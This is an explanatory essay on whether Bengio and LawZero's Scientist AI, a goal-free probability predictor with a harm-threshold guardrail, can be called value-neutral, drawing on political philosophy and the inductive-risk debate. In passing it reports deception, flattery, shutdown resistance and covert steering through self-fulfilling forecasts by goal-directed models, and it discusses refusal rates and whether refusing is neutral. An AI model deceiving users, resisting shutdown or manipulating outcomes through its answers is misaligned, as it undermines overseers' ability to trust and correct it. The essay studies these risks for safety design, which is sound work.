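# Whether harm-threshold guardrails make an AI oracle value-neutral

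## How a Scientist AI decides whether to answer

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI that answers questions and takes no other action. The Scientist AI is a design for such a system by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. A trained model estimates how probable a statement is, given the evidence. Ordinary program code around the model withholds the estimate from the user if the system predicts that the answer would raise the chance of harm too much.

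A Scientist AI has no goals of its own and would give a tobacco company and a cancer charity the same figure for the same question, which can make it look value-free. But somebody has to decide what counts as harm, how large an increase in its probability is too large, and whose injuries matter. Whether those decisions undermine the system's neutrality depends a good deal on where they enter the design.

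### Why build an oracle without goals

Answers change the world through the people who read them, so even a machine that only answers questions has some influence. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) discuss this worry in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, citing earlier work on oracles by Nick Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and others. An oracle with the goal of being right as often as possible over the long run would have a reason to use its answers to make the world easier to predict. Some forecasts also come true because somebody announced them, as when a prediction about an election changes how people vote. If several forecasts would each come true if announced, an oracle with preferences could pick the one that led to the future it preferred.

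*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways current language models could acquire goals. Developers first train the models to imitate writing by humans, who have goals. Developers then reward the models for answers that evaluators like, which favours outputs for their effects on people. The paper calls the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that a model's stated outputs may not reveal. Chatbots already show a mild form when they flatter users. More severe forms include deception and resistance to shutdown, and the paper cites experiments that found both.

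Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the means to act on the world, and goal-directedness together. The Scientist AI therefore keeps the intelligence, but has no goals and outputs only probability estimates. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) state more generally that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one future to another.

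### From data to a probability

The 2026 design has three stages, and the first is complete before any user types a question. In this stage, a process called contextualization turns every source in the training data into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the place and date. Ordinary text is recorded as a communication act by default. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society page which stated in 2025 that the Earth accelerates constantly upward. The dataset records that the society stated this. The claim itself remains a hypothesis, which should end up with a negligible probability because it fits badly with nearly everything else in the data. "Red is the best color" is likewise recorded as something somebody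 said.

The second stage is the Predictor, the part of the system that learns. It takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's plain-language account of the design, *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor receives the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05.

The training target for that number is a posterior, obtained by using Bayes' rule to update prior beliefs on data. The prior covers possible causal models of the world and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. Each record in the data then shifts weight towards the models under which that record was likely. There are too many models to calculate the posterior exactly, so a neural network approximates it. For harder questions, another component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, much as a mathematician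 might sketch a proof before judging a conjecture. The Predictor estimates how probable those statements are, and the system averages over several sets of them.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor of this kind honest in the narrow sense that its answers depend on the prior, the class of models and the data, and not on anything the answers might bring about. It can still be wrong because of thin data, a bad prior or too little computing power. To make the Predictor honest, they require consequence-invariant training, which never rewards it for the effects of its answers in the world. This amounts to one kind of neutrality. LawZero illustrates the danger of rewarding such effects with a footballer in the Brazilian team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then loses on purpose to make the prediction come true. Training on a fixed set of past records does not reward this behaviour.

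The Predictor can nonetheless forecast what would happen if the system released a given answer, since that is one more causal chain to model. The third stage, the Scaffold, depends on these forecasts. It is explicit code that people can audit, and it handles each query and contains the guardrail, the rule that withholds answers. When the guardrail withholds a probability, the user receives the symbol "noprediction" instead.

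### The release rule

The rule compares risks in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds (here, the natural logarithm). If a harm's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, its log-odds rise from about −6.91 to −6.21, a step of about 0.69. A step of that size doubles the odds from any starting point, so it would raise a probability of 0.5 to about 0.67. A rise from 0.5 to 0.501 also adds 0.001 to the probability, but increases the log-odds by only 0.004. The scale therefore gives small increases in probability far more weight when the harm is rare, which matters for what a threshold implies about losses.

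The designers first choose a harmful event, written H, which either happens or does not, and describe it in ordinary language. Suppose a user has asked a question and the Predictor has produced the answer q. The Scaffold then obtains two more estimates from the Predictor: the probability of H if the system releases q, and the probability of H if the system gives no answer to this question. The case of no answer is the abstention baseline. The guardrail puts both estimates on the log-odds scale and subtracts:

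rise = (log-odds of H if the system releases q) − (log-odds of H if it abstains)

A negative result counts as zero. If the rise reaches the release threshold α, the Scaffold withholds the answer. Otherwise, the user sees q.

Both estimates take into account the context of the question and, optionally, the history of earlier questions. A suspicious question therefore affects both estimates, and the rise from one to the other measures what the answer adds. Bengio and colleagues isolate the answer's effect by treating its release as an intervention, which in causal modelling means setting a variable from outside rather than observing its value. They handle self-fulfilling forecasts in the same way. The Scaffold looks for a value of q that the Predictor would still return after taking the announcement of q into account. If there are several, it may choose the one with the lowest estimated risk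 of H.

An answer that would make H less likely passes, but the reduction does not offset the risk of other answers. The Scaffold withholds an answer when its rise reaches α, so an α of zero would block every answer, since even a weather forecast has a rise of at least zero. Designers who want any answers have to tolerate some added risk, however small. The rule also treats silence as the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues say the threshold needs a separate analysis where silence carries its own risks, but they do not supply one.

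### A harmless question and a dangerous one

Besides its weather example, LawZero considers a user who asks whether steps X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, a question with both legitimate and murderous uses. The Predictor gives the recipe a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause an event the designers have marked as harmful. LawZero gives no baseline probability, so suppose H is a mass poisoning within the next year and has a probability of 0.01 if the system abstains. Suppose also that the designers have set α at 0.1, which tolerates an increase of up to about a tenth in the odds.

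| | Rain in Montreal | Recipe for a toxin |
|---|---|---|
| The Predictor's answer, q | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Probability of H if the system releases q | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Probability of H if it abstains | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rise in the log-odds of H | 0 | 3.75 |
| Outcome at α = 0.1 | Release | Withhold |

The Predictor computes the 55% in either case, and the refusal leaves that estimate untouched. Only the Scaffold keeps it from the user.

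LawZero describes the rule as comparing probabilities, but the formal rule compares log-odds. The choice makes no difference for the toxin, because the rise is enormous on both scales. For rarer harms, it can determine whether the AI answers. For example, an answer that raised the probability of H from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand would stay well within a limit of one percentage point, but it would raise the log-odds by 2.3, far above an α of 0.1.

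### From one answer to all of them

The release threshold applies to each answer separately. The designers also set a system threshold, A_safe, which is the largest total rise in the log-odds of H that they will accept from everything the system releases, compared with a system that never answers. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail would push the total above A_safe. They measure that total with the ideal posterior rather than the Predictor's own estimates. This is necessary because a Predictor that underestimated harm would easily pass its own guardrail.

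The total rise can exceed A_safe even if every answer stays below α. If twenty answers each raise the log-odds of H by 0.05, below an α of 0.1, and the rises add up, the total is 1, which multiplies the odds of H by about 2.7. Each check measures only the rise from its own answer, because the baseline already includes the effects of earlier answers. Even for a perfect Predictor, the 2026 paper treats staying within A_safe as an extra assumption that designers must check for their own H and deployment. It mentions a running risk budget, reduced by each released answer, as one option, but leaves the details to future work.

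The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a dangerous Predictor. The theorem groups all possible Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far their answers lie from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. The theorem states that at every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were a hundred, that probability would be at most one in ten million.

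The argument depends on R and C being small, and Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute either directly in practice. They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many underestimates of risk that all fit together. For example, they consider a Scientist AI that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, where H is severe harm to many users. With a hundred critical turns for each of a hundred users, a dangerous Predictor must err in the same direction 10,000 times. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of dangerous Predictors would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The paper offers this as a heuristic, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a trained network's errors on similar dialogues are likely to be correlated, so the true share could be larger, and nobody has estimated by how much. The paper also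 argues that C is small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards the dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by coincidence.

The theorem takes H as given. If designers picked the wrong event, the bound would apply to that event, and nothing in the mathematics would reveal the mistake. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, states that the argument does not by itself cover deliberate human misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on top of the Predictor. The guardrail might still stop some misuse, as in the toxin example, because the Predictor can forecast what a user would do with an answer. But that depends on how well the rule works in practice, and the theorem does not guarantee it.

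### How the rule developed, and what exists

The first version of the rule capped the absolute probability of harm and applied to the actions of another AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, considered how to veto a dangerous action when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They picture a committee whose members each hold a theory that fits the data. If the committee averages its forecasts, the majority can outvote the one member who is right about a danger. Their bound therefore uses the highest probability of harm that any sufficiently plausible theory gives. They prove that, with high probability, the true risk is no higher, provided the true theory had some weight in the prior. The guardrail rejects an action when this cautious figure exceeds a cutoff, C. (The 2024 paper also uses the letter α, but for how implausible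 a theory may be before it drops out of consideration.)

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes whenever a reward exceeds a limit, killing the player and ending the game. The most cautious guardrails rejected nearly every arm, so the player rarely died but earned little. A guardrail that used the average forecast prevented all deaths at strict cutoffs but allowed many at looser ones. Even a guardrail with access to the true probabilities did badly at a cutoff of 0.1. They explain that a player who takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has about a 93% chance of dying during a game. Tolerable steps accumulate in the same way, which is why A_safe is necessary in addition to α.

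The 2025 proposal introduced the Scientist AI as a general research programme and extended the check to the system's own answers. A second copy of the Scientist AI would assess whether showing people the first copy's answer might cause harm or violate ethical constraints, without changing the answer. Bengio and colleagues planned to first fine-tune an existing frontier model into a guardrail and later train a Scientist AI from scratch.

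The 2026 paper then replaced the absolute cutoff with a limit on how far an answer may raise the probability of H above the abstention baseline. Under an absolute cutoff, if H was already likely, the guardrail would have had to refuse almost every question, even a harmless one about the weather. The paper also dropped the search for the most cautious theory. The Predictor now gives a single estimate that weights competing theories and competing readings of H by their plausibility, and the designers add caution by choosing a low α. This estimate is easier to compute, but a correct, unpopular warning could make too little difference to the average, which the committee was meant to prevent.

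The 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no trained Scientist AI. It specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves empirical tests of its main assumptions to future work. According to The Logic's profile of LawZero, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Bengio began working on the project in the spring of 2024, and the team aims to create the model. In July 2026, LawZero named agentic extensions of the system as the direction of its current research.

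### What people have to supply

The rule cannot run until someone defines H, which Bengio and colleagues call a normative decision that humans should make. They do not claim to have chosen H well. Identifying the right event is, in their words, an "important and very difficult normative question", and a definition that held up under optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect H is acceptable because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. But they require training to give a minimum weight to questions about the risk of H, so the choice of H also affects how the Predictor's training is distributed across questions, although the posterior it approximates stays the same.

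People also set the two thresholds. The paper openly describes A_safe as a normative limit on acceptable risk. It describes α more technically, as a trigger that designers should set conservatively to allow for estimation errors. But α also determines which answers users receive, and measuring the Predictor's accuracy cannot settle how much added risk an answer is worth.

The wording of H determines whose harms count, and no separate symbol represents that choice. In the chatbot example, H is a severe mental-health harm to a certain number of initially healthy users. This excludes users who were already ill, as well as relatives and bystanders, so a reply that endangered only them would not raise the probability of H. In another of the paper's examples, H is a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor beyond a level that someone has to specify.

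LawZero's claim of neutrality applies to the Predictor, which it says aims to model the world "accurately and neutrally". *The Scientist AI* describes a creative generator overseen by a "neutral estimator". Bengio and colleagues do not claim that the guardrail is neutral. They describe the guarded system as intentionally sensitive to consequences, under a safety criterion that its designers impose from outside.

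## What "value-neutral" could mean

LawZero calls the Predictor neutral because it has no stake in the effects of its answers. "Neutral" can also describe a judge who applies the same law to both parties, or a country that stays out of a war. For an AI that answers some questions and refuses others, at least five meanings matter, and an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for another.

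Suppose a vaccine laboratory and an attacker who plans to release a virus both ask whether a certain mutation would let the virus escape the antibodies the current vaccine produces. The Predictor's answer is 0.7. The laboratory would use this answer to update the vaccine, and the attacker to choose a strain.

| Sense of "neutral" | What it requires | In the pathogen case |
|---|---|---|
| Disinterest | The system has no preferences about outcomes | It favours neither the vaccine nor the epidemic |
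| Dependence on evidence alone | Only evidence can change an answer | The figure stays at 0.7 unless the evidence about the mutation changes |
| Equal treatment | The same question gets the same response, whoever asks | Both askers see 0.7, or neither does |
| Neutral justification | People can defend the rules without taking sides on contested values | The reasons for releasing or withholding 0.7 do not depend on a disputed view of what matters |
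| Neutral effect | The system's responses favour no side | Neither asker gains an advantage over the other |

A Predictor that returned 0.5 for every question would be disinterested, but it would ignore the evidence. An oracle whose goal was an epidemic might give the accurate answer, 0.7, because it served that goal. Its answers would match the evidence only as long as accuracy served the goal.

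Equal treatment depends on what information the Scaffold has. If the attacker's earlier questions reveal the plan, a guardrail that applies one rule to everyone may still withhold the figure from the attacker and release it to the laboratory.

If the question arrives without any context, a laboratory and an attacker get the same response, and the estimate of harm has to average over everyone who might be asking. Let H be a deliberate outbreak, with a probability of 0.001 if the system abstains. Suppose that giving a laboratory the answer leaves this probability unchanged, while giving it to an attacker raises it to 0.1. If one asker in 10,000 is an attacker, the log-odds of H rise by about 0.01, and a guardrail with α at 0.1 releases the answer. If one in 100 is an attacker, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, and the guardrail withholds the answer even from the laboratory because of who else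 might be asking.

Neither response has a neutral effect. Releasing the figure helps both askers, though probably not equally, and withholding it delays the vaccine, which may suit the attacker. Whether the designers can justify their rule neutrally is a separate question. Nearly everyone accepts preventing an outbreak as a good reason, but people disagree about how long a vaccine should be delayed to prevent one.

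### Disinterest as a symmetry

Fornasiere and colleagues define a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. Their examples include a chess engine, which prefers winning to losing, and a classifier whose designers have given one category double weight. Bengio and colleagues turn this idea into a mathematical condition, consequence-invariance. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely beforehand, swapping their labels should not change the Predictor's answers.

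More exactly, a permitted relabelling σ rearranges the possible worlds but leaves the past as it was, and every event has the same prior probability as the event it turns into. The relabelling also turns each statement y into a corresponding statement σy. A Predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every permitted σ and every query about y in a context x,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

For tomorrow's toss of a fair coin, σ could swap heads and tails. A Predictor that assigned probability 0.6 to heads and 0.4 to tails would fail the test.

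The ideal posterior passes because it depends only on the prior and the data, and a permitted relabelling changes neither. A Predictor that always returns 0.5 also passes, so the condition captures disinterest but doesn't guarantee that a Predictor uses evidence. A real network will almost certainly fail at the start of training, because its errors will be lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the symmetry requirement to the training process, which must treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike. They concede that this is hard to certify from behaviour alone.

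The paper's main example is a random walk whose steps depend on the forecast. A marker moves one place left or right along a line of whole numbers at each step. The Predictor announces the probability of a move to the right, and the announcement becomes the actual probability, within limits of 1/4 and 3/4. (An inequality in the paper's formula would reverse this relation, but the surrounding text requires the version given here.) Every forecast between the limits is therefore accurate. A Predictor with a preferred destination could steer the marker there using only accurate forecasts, so accuracy alone cannot rule out hidden goals.

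The relevant relabelling is a mirror that swaps left and right. Let b(z) be the forecast at position z, minus 1/2, so that a positive value pushes the marker to the right. Consequence-invariance requires b(−z) = −b(z). To steer the marker towards position 5, a Predictor would have to push right at both −3 and 3, say with b = 0.2. But if b(−3) = 0.2, the condition requires b(3) = −0.2, which pushes the marker away from 5. So no consequence-invariant Predictor can steer the marker to 5 from every position.

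The condition allows steering towards 0, because pushing right from the negative side and pushing left from the positive side are symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the system's language can express, which they do not analyse. In a variant of the example, the positions form a ring and chance shifts the starting point after deployment. All positions are then interchangeable, so the Predictor cannot steer towards any particular one. How much the condition rules out therefore depends on which futures are equivalent under the prior, and they describe the result as neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior".

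An epidemic and its absence are not equally likely, so no permitted relabelling can directly swap them, though finer relabellings of the chance events behind them still apply. More importantly, H and α do not appear in the condition. The same Predictor would satisfy it whether the designers withheld the mutation figure from everyone or from nobody, and whether their reasons were neutral or partisan. The condition does not equalise effects either. Fornasiere and colleagues compare disinterested prediction to gravity, which pulls an apple down in the same way whatever the moral character of the person asleep underneath, but even in their example the apple hits that person.

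### Neutral reasons and neutral effects

Political philosophers have long debated whether a state should be neutral between conceptions of the good life, such as rival religions. They distinguish the reasons for a policy from its effects. This distinction also applies to the guardrail, because its designers, like legislators, write a general rule for people who disagree.

Patten defines neutrality of justification and neutrality of effects in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012). A state violates neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgement about the value of a particular conception of the good. It violates neutrality of effects when a policy makes one conception more successful than its rivals, relative to some baseline, and no other policy offsets the difference.

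Hardly any policy passes the test of effects. Patten, drawing on Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), points out that even basic liberties make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to flourish than it would be in a society that locks people into them. Most defenders of neutrality therefore mention this version only to set it aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*. A guardrail would fail for a similar reason, because any rule about the mutation figure changes what the laboratory and the attacker can do.

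Neutrality of justification has the opposite weakness, because it permits some plainly partial policies. Patten imagines legislators who make the majority religion official to strengthen the state's authority, without judging that religion to be true. Their reason is neutral, but the state still favours one religion. Designers could likewise release answers about pathogens only to government laboratories, purely to prevent outbreaks, and so put university laboratories at a disadvantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a possible fix, which is to also forbid the state from favouring one permissible conception of the good as a means to a neutral end.

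Patten prefers a third standard, neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to accommodate rival conceptions equally. A town that opens its field to any team treats softball and cricket alike, even if too few residents play cricket to hold a match. An oracle that answered everyone would likewise treat the laboratory and the attacker alike, though answering one would have very different results for public health from answering the other.

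A rule may also be neutral in content even if the argument for it is not. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* is the usual example. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* reports that Charles Larmore reads Mill's principles as neutral between ways of life but objects that Mill defends them by appealing to the value of individuality, which many people dispute. Thomas Nagel made a related objection to John Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Nagel argued that this apparently neutral starting point presupposed a liberal, individualistic idea of a good life.

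Patten accepts that neutrality rests on values that are not neutral. He compares it to the United States staying out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden. In his theory, neutrality rests on the value of giving people a fair opportunity to pursue their own conception of the good, and the state owes no neutrality to conceptions that would deny others that opportunity. On this view, designers can refuse the attacker without breaching any neutrality they owe, because the attack would take from other people the freedom that the attacker claims. But the refusal then rests on a substantive value that the designers have to defend and that the Predictor's lack of goals does not supply.

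Joseph Raz, a leading critic of state neutrality, objected that adhering to it strictly would endanger many cherished parts of a culture, which need political support to survive. He also distinguished taking no side between ideals from excluding ideals from political justification. A guardrail against outbreaks might be neutral in the first sense. Neutrality in the second sense is harder to achieve, since even judging an outbreak harmful relies on some view of what is good for people.

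### Whether an AI can be politically neutral

In July 2025 the White House mandated "ideologically neutral" AI for all government contractors (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*). *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that no AI could be fully neutral. It argues that neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance and civility, that a moderate position between left and right is still a political position, and that silence favours whichever side is already stronger. It adds that nobody can completely verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hard to discern, and that there are technical obstacles such as biased training data and biased human feedback.

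Only some of these arguments apply to a Scientist AI. A probability of 0.7 is an estimate about a mutation, not a compromise between two parties. The argument about silence applies to the guardrail, since a refusal can help one side, but it concerns effects. On justification, Fisher and colleagues concede that neutrality may be possible if one accepts that it rests on specific values such as tolerance, which is close to Patten's position. People could audit the guardrail's code to see what rule it applies, but not why the designers chose it.

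Fisher and colleagues recommend approximating neutrality and propose eight techniques for doing so. One technique, uniform neutrality, formalizes equal treatment as M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L), where M is the system, x is the question, and K and L are two sets of information about the user. Another is refusal, which they rate as safe and fair but unhelpful to users. They warn that a system that refuses only one side's political questions would be biased overall.

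Their own test shows how the two techniques can conflict. They wanted models to refuse conspiracy-theory questions that seemed to be in bad faith but engage with those that seemed to be in good faith. A system that sorts questions this way responds to the asker's apparent purpose, much like a guardrail meant to distinguish the attacker from the laboratory. Models also differed widely in what they refused. On 30 harmful political questions, GPT-4o refused every time, while DeepSeek's R1 failed to refuse 83% of the time.

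Stray and colleagues offer a definition of neutrality that an AI could satisfy. On a question of values, the neutral response earns as much approval as possible from opposing groups while balancing approval between them. They first discard any response if another scores higher with one group and at least as high with the other, then pick the remaining response with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂| between the two groups' approval scores. Suppose a refusal scores 0.40 with both groups, while a summary of both positions scores 0.70 and 0.68. The refusal has no gap, but it is discarded in the first step because both groups prefer the summary.

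They tested the definition on 7,434 people in the United States and 20 divisive issues. Responses with a short paragraph for each side most often came closest to the ideal. On average, the two sides' approval of these responses differed by less than 5%, and participants approved of them almost as much as they approved of responses that took their own side. This is good evidence that chatbots can discuss abortion or gun control in a way that most people accept. It is less relevant to the pathogen question, because there the system returns a number or nothing, and few people would give the attacker's approval equal weight.

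Sources disagree about whether refusal is neutral. Fisher and colleagues list it among the ways to approximate neutrality. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) sets out standards, written by senior experts, that count refusing to engage with a requested perspective as a failure of neutrality. Under these standards, an AI that argues a position at a user's request is behaving neutrally. The standards vary with the type of question, and the paper does not present them as the only or best definitions.

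### What LawZero claims

*AI Scientists*, an early blog post by Bengio, described a system that forms theories but "has no goal and it does not plan". The post also proposed rejecting actions whose probability of major harm exceeded a "tiny but human-chosen threshold". From the start, then, the claim that the system has no goal was separate from the choice of a safety rule.

Fornasiere and colleagues write in their March 2026 overview that only the estimator, their name for the Predictor, must be "a paragon of neutrality". The other component, a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments, may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving ones, provided the estimator can evaluate them neutrally. Fornasiere and colleagues do not promise equal access either. They say access to the system "will need to be restricted and regulated" because of the risk of misuse.

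Fornasiere and colleagues also acknowledge concerns about "perfect neutrality" as a human ideal. Human science, they write, is rightly shaped by the questions and interests that matter to people, and this partiality is a condition of responsibility. They cite Donna Haraway on situated knowledge, Helen Longino on the role of social values in science, and Roger Pielke Jr.'s book *The Honest Broker*. They read all three as arguing that an inquiry becomes more objective when it acknowledges the position it starts from. They propose a "disinterested witness" for machines as a safety measure, because they are not yet sure that AI can handle that kind of responsibility. They do not recommend disinterest as a model for human inquiry.

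The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues also requires designers to construct the Predictor's target neutrally, using the prior and the dataset only to form accurate beliefs. The safety argument assumes this without proving it. The paper leaves aside the possibility of somebody engineering the prior or the data to steer events.

### From a neutral Predictor to a neutral system

A reader could still assemble these descriptions into an argument that the whole system is neutral. Bengio, Fornasiere and their colleagues do not make this argument, which runs as follows:

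1. The Predictor has no goals.
2. Evidence alone determines its answers.
3. Anyone may ask.
4. The system's refusals follow a predicted probability.
5. Therefore, the system is value-neutral.

The first premise is about disinterest and applies only to the Predictor. It describes a design aim that the training conditions support but that no trained system has yet been shown to meet. The premise about evidence is true of the ideal Predictor only if "evidence" includes the prior and the class of models, and it is disputable whether those are free of values. The premise that "anyone may ask" is about equal treatment, and it applies to the people who control access rather than to the Predictor. LawZero's plans to restrict access contradict it.

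The meaning of "neutral" changes decisively when the argument turns to refusals. The Predictor supplies the probability that triggers a refusal, and that probability may depend on evidence alone. But the system refuses only because somebody chose an event to avoid and decided how much added risk to accept. The conclusion calls the whole system neutral, which suggests that its rules take no side on contested values. Yet every premise about neutrality concerned preferences, evidence or access.

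Suppose a saboteur sets the guardrail and defines H as "the laboratory develops a working vaccine". All four premises still hold: the Predictor has no goals, evidence determines its answers, anyone may ask, and refusals depend on a predicted probability. But if context reveals who is asking, the system can now give the attacker the mutation figure and withhold it from the laboratory. Nobody would call that system value-neutral, so the argument is invalid.

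A defender could add the premise that the designers chose H and α without taking sides on contested values. That would support a claim of neutral justification, but the premise is about the designers' reasons, and no fact about the Predictor can establish it. A claim of neutral effect would need another premise, which the pathogen case makes hard to believe.

The defender could instead claim only that the system applies its rule impartially once people have chosen it. This would still be valuable, because a human official might exaggerate a risk to block a rival's research or play it down for a friend, whereas a Predictor that worked as intended would have no motive to do either. A laboratory that disagreed with a refusal could then check the estimate against the evidence and take any remaining complaint to the people who chose H and α.

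## Whether the probability estimates are free of values

A laboratory that checks an estimate against the evidence assumes that the estimate reflects only the evidence. Philosophers of science have debated since the 1950s whether any scientific result can meet that standard. Their debate concerns inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and the harm such an error would do.

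### Accepting a hypothesis or reporting a probability

Few people deny that values influence science from outside. Governments decide to fund it, and scientists choose problems they care about and have prejudices that can affect their work. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, found these facts too weak to show that the scientific method itself involves values, because a critic could reply that choosing a problem comes before the science starts and that good scientists try to keep their prejudices out of their work.

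Rudner argued instead from the fact that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Since evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want much more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Statisticians make the same decision when they choose a significance level, and Rudner quoted one who saw nothing sacred in the customary levels of 5%, 1% and 0.3%. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not demanded a higher one.

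Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used this reasoning against the idea that scientists accept hypotheses. Suppose tests on a sample make it 99% probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might be probable enough for a vet to vaccinate pet monkeys but not for a physician to vaccinate children. A scientist who accepted or rejected the hypothesis for everyone would fail one of them. The strictest standard that anyone might need would be too strict for everyone else. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and let the physician and the vet decide.

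Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that to determine that the probability is p is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p, so the scientist must again decide how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He still considered the objection one of the strongest against his view, which needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability. He also admitted that actual science doesn't seem to fit his view, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a degree of confirmation.

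Levi (1960), in *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?*, defended the neutrality of science without denying that scientists accept hypotheses. He distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it. He argued that scientists who seek the truth can share a standard of caution based on the aims of inquiry, without relying on their moral views about poisoned drugs. Audi explains why the exchange between Rudner and Levi matters outside philosophy. If scientific method requires moral judgements, people can no longer appeal to it as a neutral way to decide between certain rival moral views.

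### Values in the evidence and in the wording

Philosophers once hoped to protect science from values by separating discovery, where anything may inspire a hypothesis, from justification, where only reason and evidence count. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas recounts how that hope faded as philosophers noticed values in justification too. Some of these are epistemic, such as a preference for simple theories, and many people find them harmless. Douglas argues that moral values also belong in justification, because scientists run inductive risks long before they accept a final hypothesis.

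Douglas's best-known case is about toxicologists who examined liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin. Some slides were borderline. Calling them cancerous risks a false alarm and needless regulation, while calling them healthy risks missing a danger to the public. A probability calculated from the slides therefore depends on how the toxicologists chose to classify the borderline ones. Douglas holds that values may affect how much evidence is enough, but must not count as a reason to believe that a slide shows cancer.

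*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) replied that scientists can avoid these judgements by stating their uncertainty and wording their findings carefully. A scientist who cannot responsibly assert that the sea will rise by 50 centimetres can instead give a range wide enough that nobody could reasonably doubt it. Betz thinks it short-sighted to treat probabilities as the only way to express uncertainty, and he points to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A reply to him, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that the panel still has to translate its claims for its readers, and that this raises the problem of inductive risk again.

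Steele also revives Rudner's conclusion in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, by looking at the form in which scientists must report their results. For example, advisers may have to fit a vague state of uncertainty to a standard scale of likelihood, and the people they advise can make different mistakes depending on whether they round up or down.

### The Predictor as Jeffrey's scientist

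The Scientist AI comes close to Jeffrey's division of labour. The Predictor returns a probability for any statement, including those that textbooks state as laws, so it would remove much of the practical difficulty Jeffrey saw in his own proposal. The guardrail makes the decision Rudner described, because it in effect accepts or rejects the hypothesis that an answer is safe enough to release, and α determines how much added risk is too much.

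Jeffrey, however, wanted the physician and the vet to decide for themselves. The guardrail's decision comes before either of them sees the probability estimate. Unless the Scaffold has information about their purposes, a single decision has to serve both, which is the conflict Jeffrey hoped to avoid.

Rudner's regress also has a counterpart in the design. A prior and a dataset determine a definite posterior, but nobody can compute it exactly. The statement "the posterior probability that this recipe works is below 0.6" is therefore either true or false, and the Predictor can estimate how probable it is. That second estimate also comes from limited computation, and a user could ask for a third. Jeffrey's answer works at every level, because nobody has to treat any of the estimates as certain.

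It works less well for the decision to stop training. When developers use a Predictor, they accept the hypothesis that its errors are small enough. Bengio and colleagues require them to choose between saved versions of the model using only measures computed from the fixed dataset. Such measures can rank the versions, but they cannot show that the best one is good enough to screen questions about viruses. Giving a true-or-false verdict instead of a probability also requires accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The 2026 paper describes a mode that returns "True" for estimates close enough to 1, "False" for estimates close enough to 0, and "Unknown" otherwise. Somebody has to set the two cutoffs, and as with drugs and belt buckles, how strict they should be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

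Steele's worry about rounding matters little for ordinary probabilities, which the Predictor can report to many digits, but it matters for very rare events. To keep the log-odds finite, Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below a small number ε with ε before taking the logarithm. The choice of ε therefore determines which risks are too small to count. With ε at one in a million, for example, an answer that raised the probability of a catastrophe from one in a billion to one in ten million would register as no increase.

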